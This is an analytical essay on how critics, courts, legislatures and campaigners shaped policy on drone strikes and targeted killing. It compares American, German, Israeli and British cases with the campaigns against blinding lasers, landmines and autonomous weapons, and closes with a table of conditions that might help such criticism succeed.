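In *Killing Norms Softly*, Banka and Quinn (2018) attribute the acceptance of targeted killing mainly to the government's actions. They argue that from 1976 to 2001, American officials acted as though a presidential ban on assassination prevented the CIA from setting out to kill particular people. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration reinterpreted the ban to permit such killings.

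Banka and Quinn argue that "quasi-secrecy" can work better than open debate when a government wants to change a rule against targeted killing. Officials keep a programme formally secret, but leaks and selective disclosures let the public know that it exists. People get used to the practice before anyone asks them to approve it, and the government avoids the risks of full disclosure. Banka and Quinn argue that the case shows this approach can work, but they do not claim that officials planned it from the start.

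Targeted killing may have started to become normal before most of the critical literature appeared. Strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, and Kreps dates the first polls on drone strikes to 2011. That timing makes it hard to blame the critics for the initial acceptance. Without earlier polls, though, nobody can show that Americans moved from opposing the strikes to accepting them, and they may have approved all along.

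The partial disclosures that made the drone programme familiar also worked against the government by helping the programme's critics win the release of documents in court.

### Human Rights Watch and the new norm

Jose (2017), in *Not completely the new normal*, describes how Human Rights Watch tried to stop targeted killing from becoming an accepted international practice. Jose studied the group's letters, statements and testimony from before and after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011.

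Human Rights Watch had told Obama in 2010 that treating the whole world as a battlefield undermined the protections of international law. Many governments and UN officials had also criticised targeted killing. Bin Laden's death changed the mood, and even the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said he was relieved. But Human Rights Watch said it lacked the information to judge whether the killing was lawful and asked the US government for the facts.

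Human Rights Watch later became more confrontational, though with a more modest aim. According to Jose, it seems to have accepted that targeted killing might become normal and tried to keep the exceptions narrow. It wanted the CIA to stop carrying out strikes and the government to presume that unidentified people were civilians. In 2013 its director, Kenneth Roth, argued that the threat from al-Qaeda no longer met the legal standard for a war, which would have removed the main justification for the programme. His argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that human rights lawyers only wanted the war to be fought more carefully.

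Jose also thinks officials' praise for the strikes' precision backfired, because each civilian death was then evidence against their claim that drones spared civilians. When a strike hit a wedding procession in Yemen in December 2013 and may have killed up to 12 civilians, Human Rights Watch used the government's own standard to demand an investigation.

Jose credits this pressure with some of the concessions of 2016, when the White House published casualty totals and Obama signed Executive Order 13732. The evidence is mostly that the concessions matched the demands, which other groups were also making. Trump later revoked the order's requirement to publish yearly figures, so part of the success was temporary.

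Part of Jose's theory supports Moyn's argument. Jose distinguishes arguing about whether a practice should exist from arguing about when and how it applies, and cites research suggesting that the second kind can strengthen a norm. By 2016, Human Rights Watch and its partners were mainly asking what made a targeted killing lawful. The groups that asked Trump in 2018 to keep Obama's near-certainty standard had made the same shift. They had good reason to defend the best rule available, but in doing so they also treated strikes that met it as the acceptable alternative.

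### Evidence that would separate restraint from legitimation

The same rule can restrain killing and make it more acceptable. If the near-certainty rule saved bystanders in Pakistan and also quietened objections to the campaign, both its defenders and its critics would be partly right. Deaths per strike can't show the rule's full effect, because a government that kills fewer bystanders in each strike may strike more often or for more years. Assessing that effect would require knowing whether the rules changed the number of strikes, where they happened and how long the campaigns lasted.

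The record in Pakistan is more consistent with restraint, since both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike fell. But the number of strikes was already falling before the stricter standard is likely to have taken effect.

The years after the rules loosened are a better test of Moyn's argument. If humane rules were keeping the campaign politically acceptable, weakening them should have made it harder to continue. But strikes in Somalia rose steeply after 2017 and again in 2025. This suggests that the rules restrained the military more than they protected the programme from opposition. The test is imperfect because few Americans follow the war in Somalia, and because a practice that strict rules helped to normalise might remain acceptable without them.

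Records of internal debates would help more. Heupel and colleagues found that supporters of the 2013 rules expected them to quieten critics, so at least some officials saw legitimacy as a benefit. A memorandum in which an official warned that the strikes would have to stop unless the president adopted the critics' demands would be strong evidence that meeting those demands prolonged the campaign. A file of proposed strikes that officials rejected for lack of near certainty and never carried out later would be strong evidence of restraint.

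An experiment could test how criticism and reform affect public support for drone strikes. One group would read nothing about the strikes, a second would read criticism from Human Rights Watch, and a third would read the same criticism followed by news that the president had adopted the rule the organization asked for. All three would then say whether the campaign should continue for another five years. If support was higher in the third group than in the first, criticism followed by reform would have made the campaign more acceptable. If it was lower, the reform would not have fully reversed the loss of support caused by the criticism.

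## Comparisons with other countries and other weapons

Comparing the American drone program with other cases helps show which conditions made criticism effective. The United States already owned armed drones, used them regularly, and could change its rules without anyone else's approval by the time most critics wrote about its strikes. Germany did not approve missiles for its drones until 2022, so critics there had years to try to stop the purchase. Israeli judges agreed to rule on targeted killing, which American judges would not do, and treaty negotiators took up several other weapons.

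### Germany's ten-year argument

Germany's armed forces had used unarmed drones for decades when the defence minister asked for armed ones in 2012, according to RUSI's *The Latecomer*. Much of the debate that followed was about American drones. Berlin Policy Journal's *Droned Out* counts 102 mentions of drones in the German parliament between 2006 and 2014, almost half of them about American ones. In a January 2013 session on arming German drones, members talked so much about Pakistan that a liberal MP asked what it had to do with "our procurement plans, for God's sake".

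According to the journal, this preoccupation kept useful equipment from German soldiers. But it was reasonable to ask how a government might use a weapon that its closest ally was using for targeted killing. Later that year the Christian Democrats (CDU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) formed a coalition and stated in their agreement that they categorically opposed extra-legal killings with drones.

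In 2018 the Bundestag approved the lease of five missile-capable Heron TP drones from Israel, but no missiles for them. That year's coalition agreement required a detailed legal, constitutional and ethical assessment before missiles could be approved, a requirement no American president faced before arming drones.

Germany's defence ministry held public discussions in 2020 and summarised them for parliament in its *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020). The report's ethics chapter includes arguments familiar from the American debate. Unnamed critics had objected that drones shift risk from soldiers to bystanders, that crews who are safe may fire more readily, and that civilian deaths radicalise survivors. Drone crews replied that they understood very well what they were doing, and that the worst strain came from watching an ambush without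 being able to help.

The ministry gave the example of a Taliban attack on the German camp in Kunduz in August 2019. Soldiers watched through an unarmed drone as the Taliban set up a launcher and fired eight rockets, four of which landed in the camp. Nobody was hurt, because the drone gave some warning. The ministry argued that an armed drone could have destroyed the launcher. Opponents pointed out that no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014, according to *Heron TP in Israel German government arms its drones* (2022).

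The ministry also proposed 15 principles for using armed drones. One was that planners should consider the psychological effects on civilians, especially from where the drones flew and for how long. Witnesses in North Waziristan had described this harm to the Stanford and New York University researchers, and the American near-certainty standard did not cover it.

### The refusal of 2020 and the approval of 2022

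In December 2020 the SPD, which had at first signalled agreement, refused to approve the missiles. DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020) quotes the party's leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, as saying that only a very thin line separated defending soldiers from "killing with a joystick". He also said parliament had not debated the subject enough. Even the Greens, who opposed armed drones, found that claim hard to believe after so many years of discussion.

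RUSI attributes the reversal to the SPD's left wing and notes that an election year was about to begin. The arguments had hardly changed since the summer, so electoral politics probably explains the timing better than a new moral insight. But the left wing could cite the moral argument as a respectable reason to refuse. The SPD was able to block the purchase through its finance minister, Olaf Scholz, who did not forward the procurement request to the parliamentary committees that had to approve it.

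The CDU defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, called the refusal "a bitter day for our Bundeswehr" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). But it took away little that the armed forces already had, since they had never flown an armed drone.

The SPD then set up a working group of politicians, soldiers, a peace researcher and a professor of international law. The group's final report, SPD (2021), concluded in October 2021 that the party could consider arming the drones under strict conditions. Two members dissented from this recommendation, but all members agreed on the conditions. The group had asked whether drones lower the threshold for using force, and whether soldiers escorted by an armed drone would take greater risks and so cancel out the protection. The second question is a battlefield version of the moral hazard argument.

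The group's reading list consists mainly of legal opinions, parliamentary research, party papers, think-tank studies and a UN report on targeted killing. None of the philosophers who led the English-language debate appear on it. The list does include a statement to a parliamentary hearing by the lawyer Andreas Schüller. Schüller (2020) argued in *Werkzeuge für den Völkerrechtsbruch* that Germany should not arm its drones while the government held views on international law that courts and many scholars rejected. Like Boyle, he worried more about the legal doctrine than about the aircraft.

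After the 2021 election the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the Free Democrats. Their coalition agreement in November allowed armed drones under "binding and transparent conditions", according to Overt Defense's *German Coalition Deal Greenlights Armed Drones, Tornado Replacement* (2021). Russia invaded Ukraine three months later. On 6 April 2022 parliamentary committees approved 140 missiles for €152.6 million, 60 of them for training.

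AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) reports that the defence ministry told the committees Russia's attack had made the missiles urgent. The invasion may have sped up the purchase, but the coalition had already agreed to it in principle. The invasion was also an odd reason to arm the Heron TP. Anja Dahlmann, a drone expert at a Berlin think tank, had told DW in 2020 that an enemy with air defences would quickly shoot down slow drones like it.

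The conditions developed over the same two years. The last column of the table is based on press reports of the draft resolution, including Overt Defense's *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement* (2022).

| Subject | Ministry, July 2020 | SPD group, October 2021 | Resolution, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Must approve armed deployments, as for other weapons | Must name armed drones in each mandate | Must explicitly approve armed drones for each mission |
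| Crews | In the area of operations | Controls and decision-makers in the area of operations | In the area of operations |
| Killing suspects | No unlawful killings | Explicit ban on extra-legal killings | "Targeted killings" prohibited |
| Rules | 15 published principles | Binding, public rules for deployment | Binding principles that two committees must approve |

The requirement to base crews in the area of operations partly answers the objection to killing from a safe distance, though a pilot in a guarded camp is still much safer than the person being targeted. American officials could not meet that objection while their crews worked from Nevada. It was an easy concession for Germany because its crews had already flown unarmed drones from a camp in Afghanistan.

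Parliamentary approval was the more important condition because it let legislators refuse armed drones for a particular mission. The opposition disliked the conditions. In *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, Frei (2022) welcomed the missiles on behalf of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party but complained that the government had combined them with a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces.

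### What the delay achieved

Armed drones gradually became politically acceptable in Germany even before the invasion. Polle (2026), in *To Procure or Not to Procure*, studied more than 500 parliamentary documents and attributed the change to causes including the normalisation of drone technology, new members of parliament, revised party positions and a lack of new arguments. The critics' strong case against American practice lost force as supporters kept promising that Germany would behave differently.

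The critics delayed Germany's armed drones by about ten years and obtained conditions on their use. It is impossible to say whether they saved any lives, because nobody knows how Germany would have used the drones in Afghanistan or Mali. According to DW, American practice shaped the German debate more than anything else did. The literature and reporting on US strikes may therefore have had more effect on German procurement than on American targeting.

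Germany's reluctance did not extend to the next generation of weapons. In December 2022 the government expected to have its first armed Heron TP drones in mid-2024 and planned to arm that drone's successor too, according to its *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved a first order, for €540 million, of attack drones that fly into their targets and explode. *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) reports that the government plans to buy tens of thousands and that a brigade in Lithuania will receive the first. An SPD member of the committee told AFP that the whole programme would cost about €9 billion.

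German politicians spent a decade arguing over five drones for missions against insurgents, but they accepted many more once they expected to need them against Russia.

### The Israeli Supreme Court

Israel began openly killing Palestinian militants from the air in late 2000, using helicopters, jets and drones. Two human rights groups asked the country's Supreme Court to stop the practice. The government argued that judges should not rule on military operations, an argument that usually succeeded in American lawsuits over drone strikes. The Israeli judges rejected it and decided the case in December 2006.

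In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Israeli Supreme Court justices Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch refused the blanket ban on targeted killing that the petitioning groups wanted, as JTA's *After Five Years of Deliberation, Court Allows ‘targeted Killings’* (2006) reports. They held that customary international law neither always prohibits nor always permits such killings. The army must examine each case beforehand, and an independent investigation must follow, subject to review by the court.

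Chief Justice Aharon Barak set four conditions, which Crimes of War (2006) summarises. The army needs well-founded information about the target. It may not kill someone if it can remove the threat by less harmful means, such as arrest and trial. An independent investigation must follow each strike, and the expected harm to nearby civilians must be proportionate.

The second condition resembled Obama's preference for capture, but it came more than six years earlier and was based on law rather than presidential policy. The third went further than any American rule, because the critics never persuaded a president to accept independent investigation of every strike.

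In the judgment, Barak also cited legal scholars by name, including the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who had written an expert opinion for the petitioners. Judges have to give reasons and cite authorities, but the people who wrote the American rules did not have to. The absence of citations in those rules is therefore weak evidence that they had read no scholarship.

It is less clear whether the army obeyed the ruling. In 2008 the newspaper *Haaretz* published leaked military documents suggesting that commanders had approved killings when arrest might have been possible. The army denied breaking the ruling, and a court later jailed the former soldier who leaked the documents. The independent investigations were slow. A commission took until 2011 to report on a 2002 bombing in Gaza that killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and at least 13 civilians. It judged the civilian harm disproportionate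 in hindsight, blamed poor intelligence and recommended no prosecutions.

The judgment remained in force during the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, when the war began, the army had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, even if the targets were low-ranking fighters. The army said its operations complied with the law. Under a proportionality test, commanders first decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and a court that reviews a few cases years later can do little about thousands of strikes.

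### Two philosophers and the Israeli army

Israel also has an unusually direct example of a philosopher writing for an army. Asa Kasher of Tel Aviv University had helped write the Israeli military's code of ethics. He and Amos Yadlin, a general who later ran military intelligence, published "Military Ethics of Fighting Terror" in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2005. The paper set out principles for fighting terrorists who live among civilians and defended targeted killing when necessary to prevent an attack.

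The most disputed part was a ranking of the people a state must try to protect. Kasher and Yadlin put the state's own civilians first, then other civilians under its effective control, then its soldiers, and last, civilians in territory it did not control. They argued that a soldier, often a conscript, is "a citizen in uniform", and that the state needs a compelling justification for endangering him. They also argued that the state owes less to people it does not govern, especially when terrorists have chosen to fight from among them.

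The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in the *New York Review of Books* in May 2009, after a war in Gaza. They argued that the distinction between combatants and civilians matters more than nationality. In their view, because soldiers carry weapons and threaten others, they have to accept some additional risk to avoid killing people who do neither.

Margalit and Walzer imagined that Hezbollah had captured an Israeli kibbutz. In one version its fighters mingle with Israeli civilians, and in others with foreign volunteers or with villagers brought from Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer held that Israeli soldiers should take the same care to avoid harming the civilians in every version. Kasher and Yadlin answered that a state has special duties to its own citizens, and that the army can warn civilians to leave before it attacks.

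The kibbutz example is persuasive because the civilians are equally harmless in every version. Special duties may explain why Israel should spend more on rescuing Israelis, but they do not easily justify accepting more deaths among innocent foreigners. Drones remove part of the conflict between protecting soldiers and sparing civilians, because a drone crew can wait for bystanders to leave without risking a soldier's life. The principle of unnecessary risk that Strawser later defended would then support using drones, and the army could meet Margalit and Walzer's demand for care with much less risk to its soldiers.

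Kasher told *Haaretz* in 2009 that successive chiefs of staff had accepted his and Yadlin's ideas in principle, although the document had not become binding. This is his own account, and the officers may already have held these views. Still, few philosophers of drone warfare could claim as much access. Kasher's co-author was a general, and he offered commanders reasons to protect their own troops, which they already wanted to do. Margalit and Walzer, writing in a magazine, asked soldiers to accept more danger.

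### Britain's parliamentary inquiry

In September 2015, British Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that a Royal Air Force drone had killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff, in Syria the month before. The House of Commons had voted in 2013 against military action in Syria, so Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry.

The committee published its report, *The Government's Policy on the Use of Drones for Targeted Killing*, in May 2016. It accepted that killing a suspect abroad could sometimes be lawful, but wanted the government to explain the legal basis, say what it meant by an imminent attack, and arrange independent scrutiny afterwards. Ministers had denied having a policy of targeted killing, but the committee concluded that the government did have a policy of using lethal force abroad against terrorism suspects, even outside armed conflict. It warned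 that unclear law could expose military personnel to prosecution.

These requests resembled the disclosure demands of the ten American groups, and the government could have met them without grounding any aircraft. But the committee could only make recommendations. In its response that October, the government restated its right of self-defence and declined to discuss hypothetical operations. It also suggested that the law of war would be an important guide even outside armed conflict, which worried the committee because that law permits more killing than human rights law.

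In January 2017, the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, explained in a speech how the government judged whether an attack was imminent. He listed factors such as the probability and scale of the attack and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. He took the list from a 2012 article by Daniel Bethlehem in the *American Journal of International Law*, which he credited.

This is one of the clearest links between a published article and a government's position on targeted killing. But Bethlehem had been the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, and he had developed his principles in discussions with lawyers from several governments. He interpreted imminence broadly, which gave ministers more freedom than human rights lawyers wanted. The committee probably helped to make the government explain its position, but the explanation came from Bethlehem.

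### Small drones in Ukraine and Sudan

Most of the literature concerns large drones that a few states flew against people who could not shoot back. In Ukraine, both armies use huge numbers of small drones that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. The operator often wears goggles that show the drone's camera view, and either steers the drone into a vehicle or person or drops a grenade from it.

UN human rights monitors counted 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by these short-range drones in Ukraine in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured the year before. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro river in Kherson province amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians since July 2024. In October the commission found that the attacks also amounted to the crime of forcible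 transfer, because they were driving people out of their homes. The monitors have also recorded civilian casualties from Ukrainian drones in Russian-occupied territory.

In Sudan, both the army and the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting it, use drones far from the front line. A drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher in September 2025 reportedly killed more than 70 people. That December, strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, in South Kordofan, killed 114 people, including 63 children, according to the World Health Organization.

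Much of the older debate has little bearing on this. Ukrainian and Russian operators target each other, so the objection to riskless killing does not apply in the same way. Deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime, so judging an attack on a kindergarten does not require a theory of imminence. The critics' main requests, such as publishing legal memoranda and informing Congress, depend on a government having to answer to courts, journalists or voters.

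Some of the earlier work also applies to Ukraine. The phone records from Yemen showed that people fled even from strikes that killed no civilians, and the UN commission found displacement on a much larger scale in Ukraine. Chamayou's comparison of drone strikes to a manhunt fits a drone pilot chasing a cyclist through Kherson better than it fits many American strikes.

The Ukrainian evidence also weakens a common defence of drones, made by Strawser, Obama and others, that a crew with a clear view can avoid hitting bystanders. A clear view can also help an operator who wants to hit them, so the benefit depends on the operator's intentions and orders.

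Alston and Zenko were right that armed drones would spread, but they expected other states to copy the American legal arguments and practice. The fighters who attacked a hospital in Sudan did not need an American precedent, so stricter American rules would probably have made little difference there. Controls on the supply of drones and parts would have been more relevant. The SPD's group proposed such controls in 2021, after seeing drones used in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. It wanted states to export armed drones only to countries that accepted common principles for using them.

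### Blinding lasers and landmines

Campaigners have sometimes persuaded states to give up a weapon altogether. In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together doctors and military experts to study what these lasers would do.

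Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes in May 1995. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but in September it announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind. It cancelled one of the main programmes soon after states agreed the protocol.

The request to ban blinding lasers was narrow, because armies could keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people. The protocol also does not cover blindness that results incidentally from the lawful use of these lasers. No army depended on blinding lasers in battle, and soldiers feared facing them. Governments therefore gave up little by banning them, and could do so before factories, training and doctrine created an interest in keeping them.

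Landmines were a harder case because armies had used them for generations. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. It asked states to stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. The request was easy to understand, and the campaign could show photographs of children who had lost legs years after a war ended. Nylen contrasts human security campaigns that unite around such a message with the divided campaign against drones.

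The campaign also had a military argument. In 1996 the ICRC published a study by a retired British brigadier, who found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided the outcome of battles. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the conclusion. Armies could instead use anti-vehicle mines, other obstacles and ordinary firepower.

States negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons worked by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only to tighter restrictions on landmines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, where it considered mines important to defending the South.

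The Mine Ban Treaty reduced the use and trade of mines and led states to destroy tens of millions of them. But it allows members to withdraw after six months' notice. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice because they feared a Russian invasion, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. The treaty was binding and lasted longer than most presidential drone rules, but these governments left it once they decided that mines were valuable again.

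Drones were a much less promising target for a ban because the United States already depended on them, jets and commando raids were obvious substitutes, and critics disagreed about whether the aircraft itself was the problem.

### Autonomous weapons

Scholars took up autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, early. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that if such a weapon committed an atrocity, it might be impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible. In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for limits on military robots.

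Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012 and called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive required designs that allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it required senior officials to approve certain kinds of weapon before development and again before use.

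The report did not prompt the directive, which came out two days later. A Pentagon working group had been drafting the directive for more than a year, though its members may have known the earlier academic debate. The directive did not ban anything outright, since senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside its general limits.

Human Rights Watch cited Sparrow and other researchers in *Losing Humanity*, its report on autonomous weapons, which shows that academic arguments reached campaigners. The campaigners then helped to put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have discussed them since 2014. This link between scholarship and diplomacy is clearer than any in the drone debate.

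Talks on autonomous weapons have not yet led to a comparable result. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, which lets a few military powers block a treaty that most members want. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the expert group's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. That November, a committee of the UN General Assembly backed further work by 156 votes to 5, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The group's mandate ran until the CCW's review conference in November 2026, and the group began its last year of work with a draft text but no agreement that the result would be legally binding.

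The military value of autonomy also rose during the talks. Jamming breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies in Ukraine want drones that can finish an attack without it. Germany supports an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its government defines them as weapons completely beyond human control. In 2022 the government told parliament that it planned to buy weapons with autonomous functions. A government can support a ban defined this way without giving up much that its army wants.

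### The American rules on military AI

President Biden issued a broader set of rules in October 2024. National Security Memorandum 25 and its framework prohibited some uses of AI in national security, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and required agencies to manage the risks. President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that its replacement has no comparable framework for protecting rights. EPIC is an American privacy group that campaigns for stronger regulation.

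The administration presents the change differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", while the new one keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI. The new memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or modify an AI system on which American forces depend without prior approval. This limits a possible outside check on the government, since a supplier might otherwise have switched off a system to stop a use it opposed.

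As with the drone rules, one president undid another's restrictions without a vote in Congress. By contrast, Directive 3000.09 has so far survived changes of administration. The first Trump administration kept it, the Biden administration updated it in 2023, and the 2026 memorandum orders another update rather than abolishing it. The Pentagon wrote the directive for its own use and kept the power to approve exceptions, so successive administrations had less reason to remove it.

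### The cases side by side

The table compares ten cases on five conditions that might help criticism succeed. "Veto" means that a body outside the executive could block the policy or impose a rule. "Low cost" means that granting the main demand would have required the armed forces to give up little they valued at the time.

| Case | Specific demand | Decision not yet taken | Veto | Low cost | Binding law | Result |
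|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strike rules, 2013 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Tightened, then reversed twice |
| US casualty reports, section 1057 | Yes | No | Yes: Congress | Yes | Yes | Still in force, often late |
| German armed drones | Yes | Yes | Yes: coalition partner and parliament | Yes, until 2022 | Partly: parliament must consent | Ten-year delay, then approval with conditions |
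| Israeli targeted killing | Yes | No | Yes: Supreme Court | No | Yes | No ban, legal conditions, doubtful compliance |
| British targeted killing | Yes | No | No: committee could only advise | Yes | No | Government explained its test of imminence |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Landmines | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Banned by most states, five withdrawals |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Partly | No: states opposed to a treaty can block it | No | No | Talks since 2014 |
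| US rules on military AI, 2024 | Partly | Partly | No | Disputed | No | Replaced in 2026 |
| Small drones in Ukraine and Sudan | No | No | No | No | Yes: law already protects civilians | More civilian casualties |

Nearly every campaign made a specific demand, so that alone was clearly not enough for success. The blinding laser ban, the most complete success, required armies to give up little, and most had not yet decided whether to adopt the weapons. Opponents of armed drones in Germany had the same advantages for years, but the country approved the drones after the SPD and the Greens, who could have refused, changed their position. Binding law made restrictions harder to remove, but it did not prevent the withdrawals from the landmine treaty or the attacks on civilians in Sudan.

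Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which can combine in 32 ways even if each is either present or absent. Several ratings are also disputable, especially those for military cost, because armies tend to exaggerate the value of a weapon they might lose. The cases are not independent, since Human Rights Watch worked on most of them and Germans were reacting to American strikes. All ten drew public attention, so the table leaves out weapons that states quietly abandoned or adopted without a campaign.
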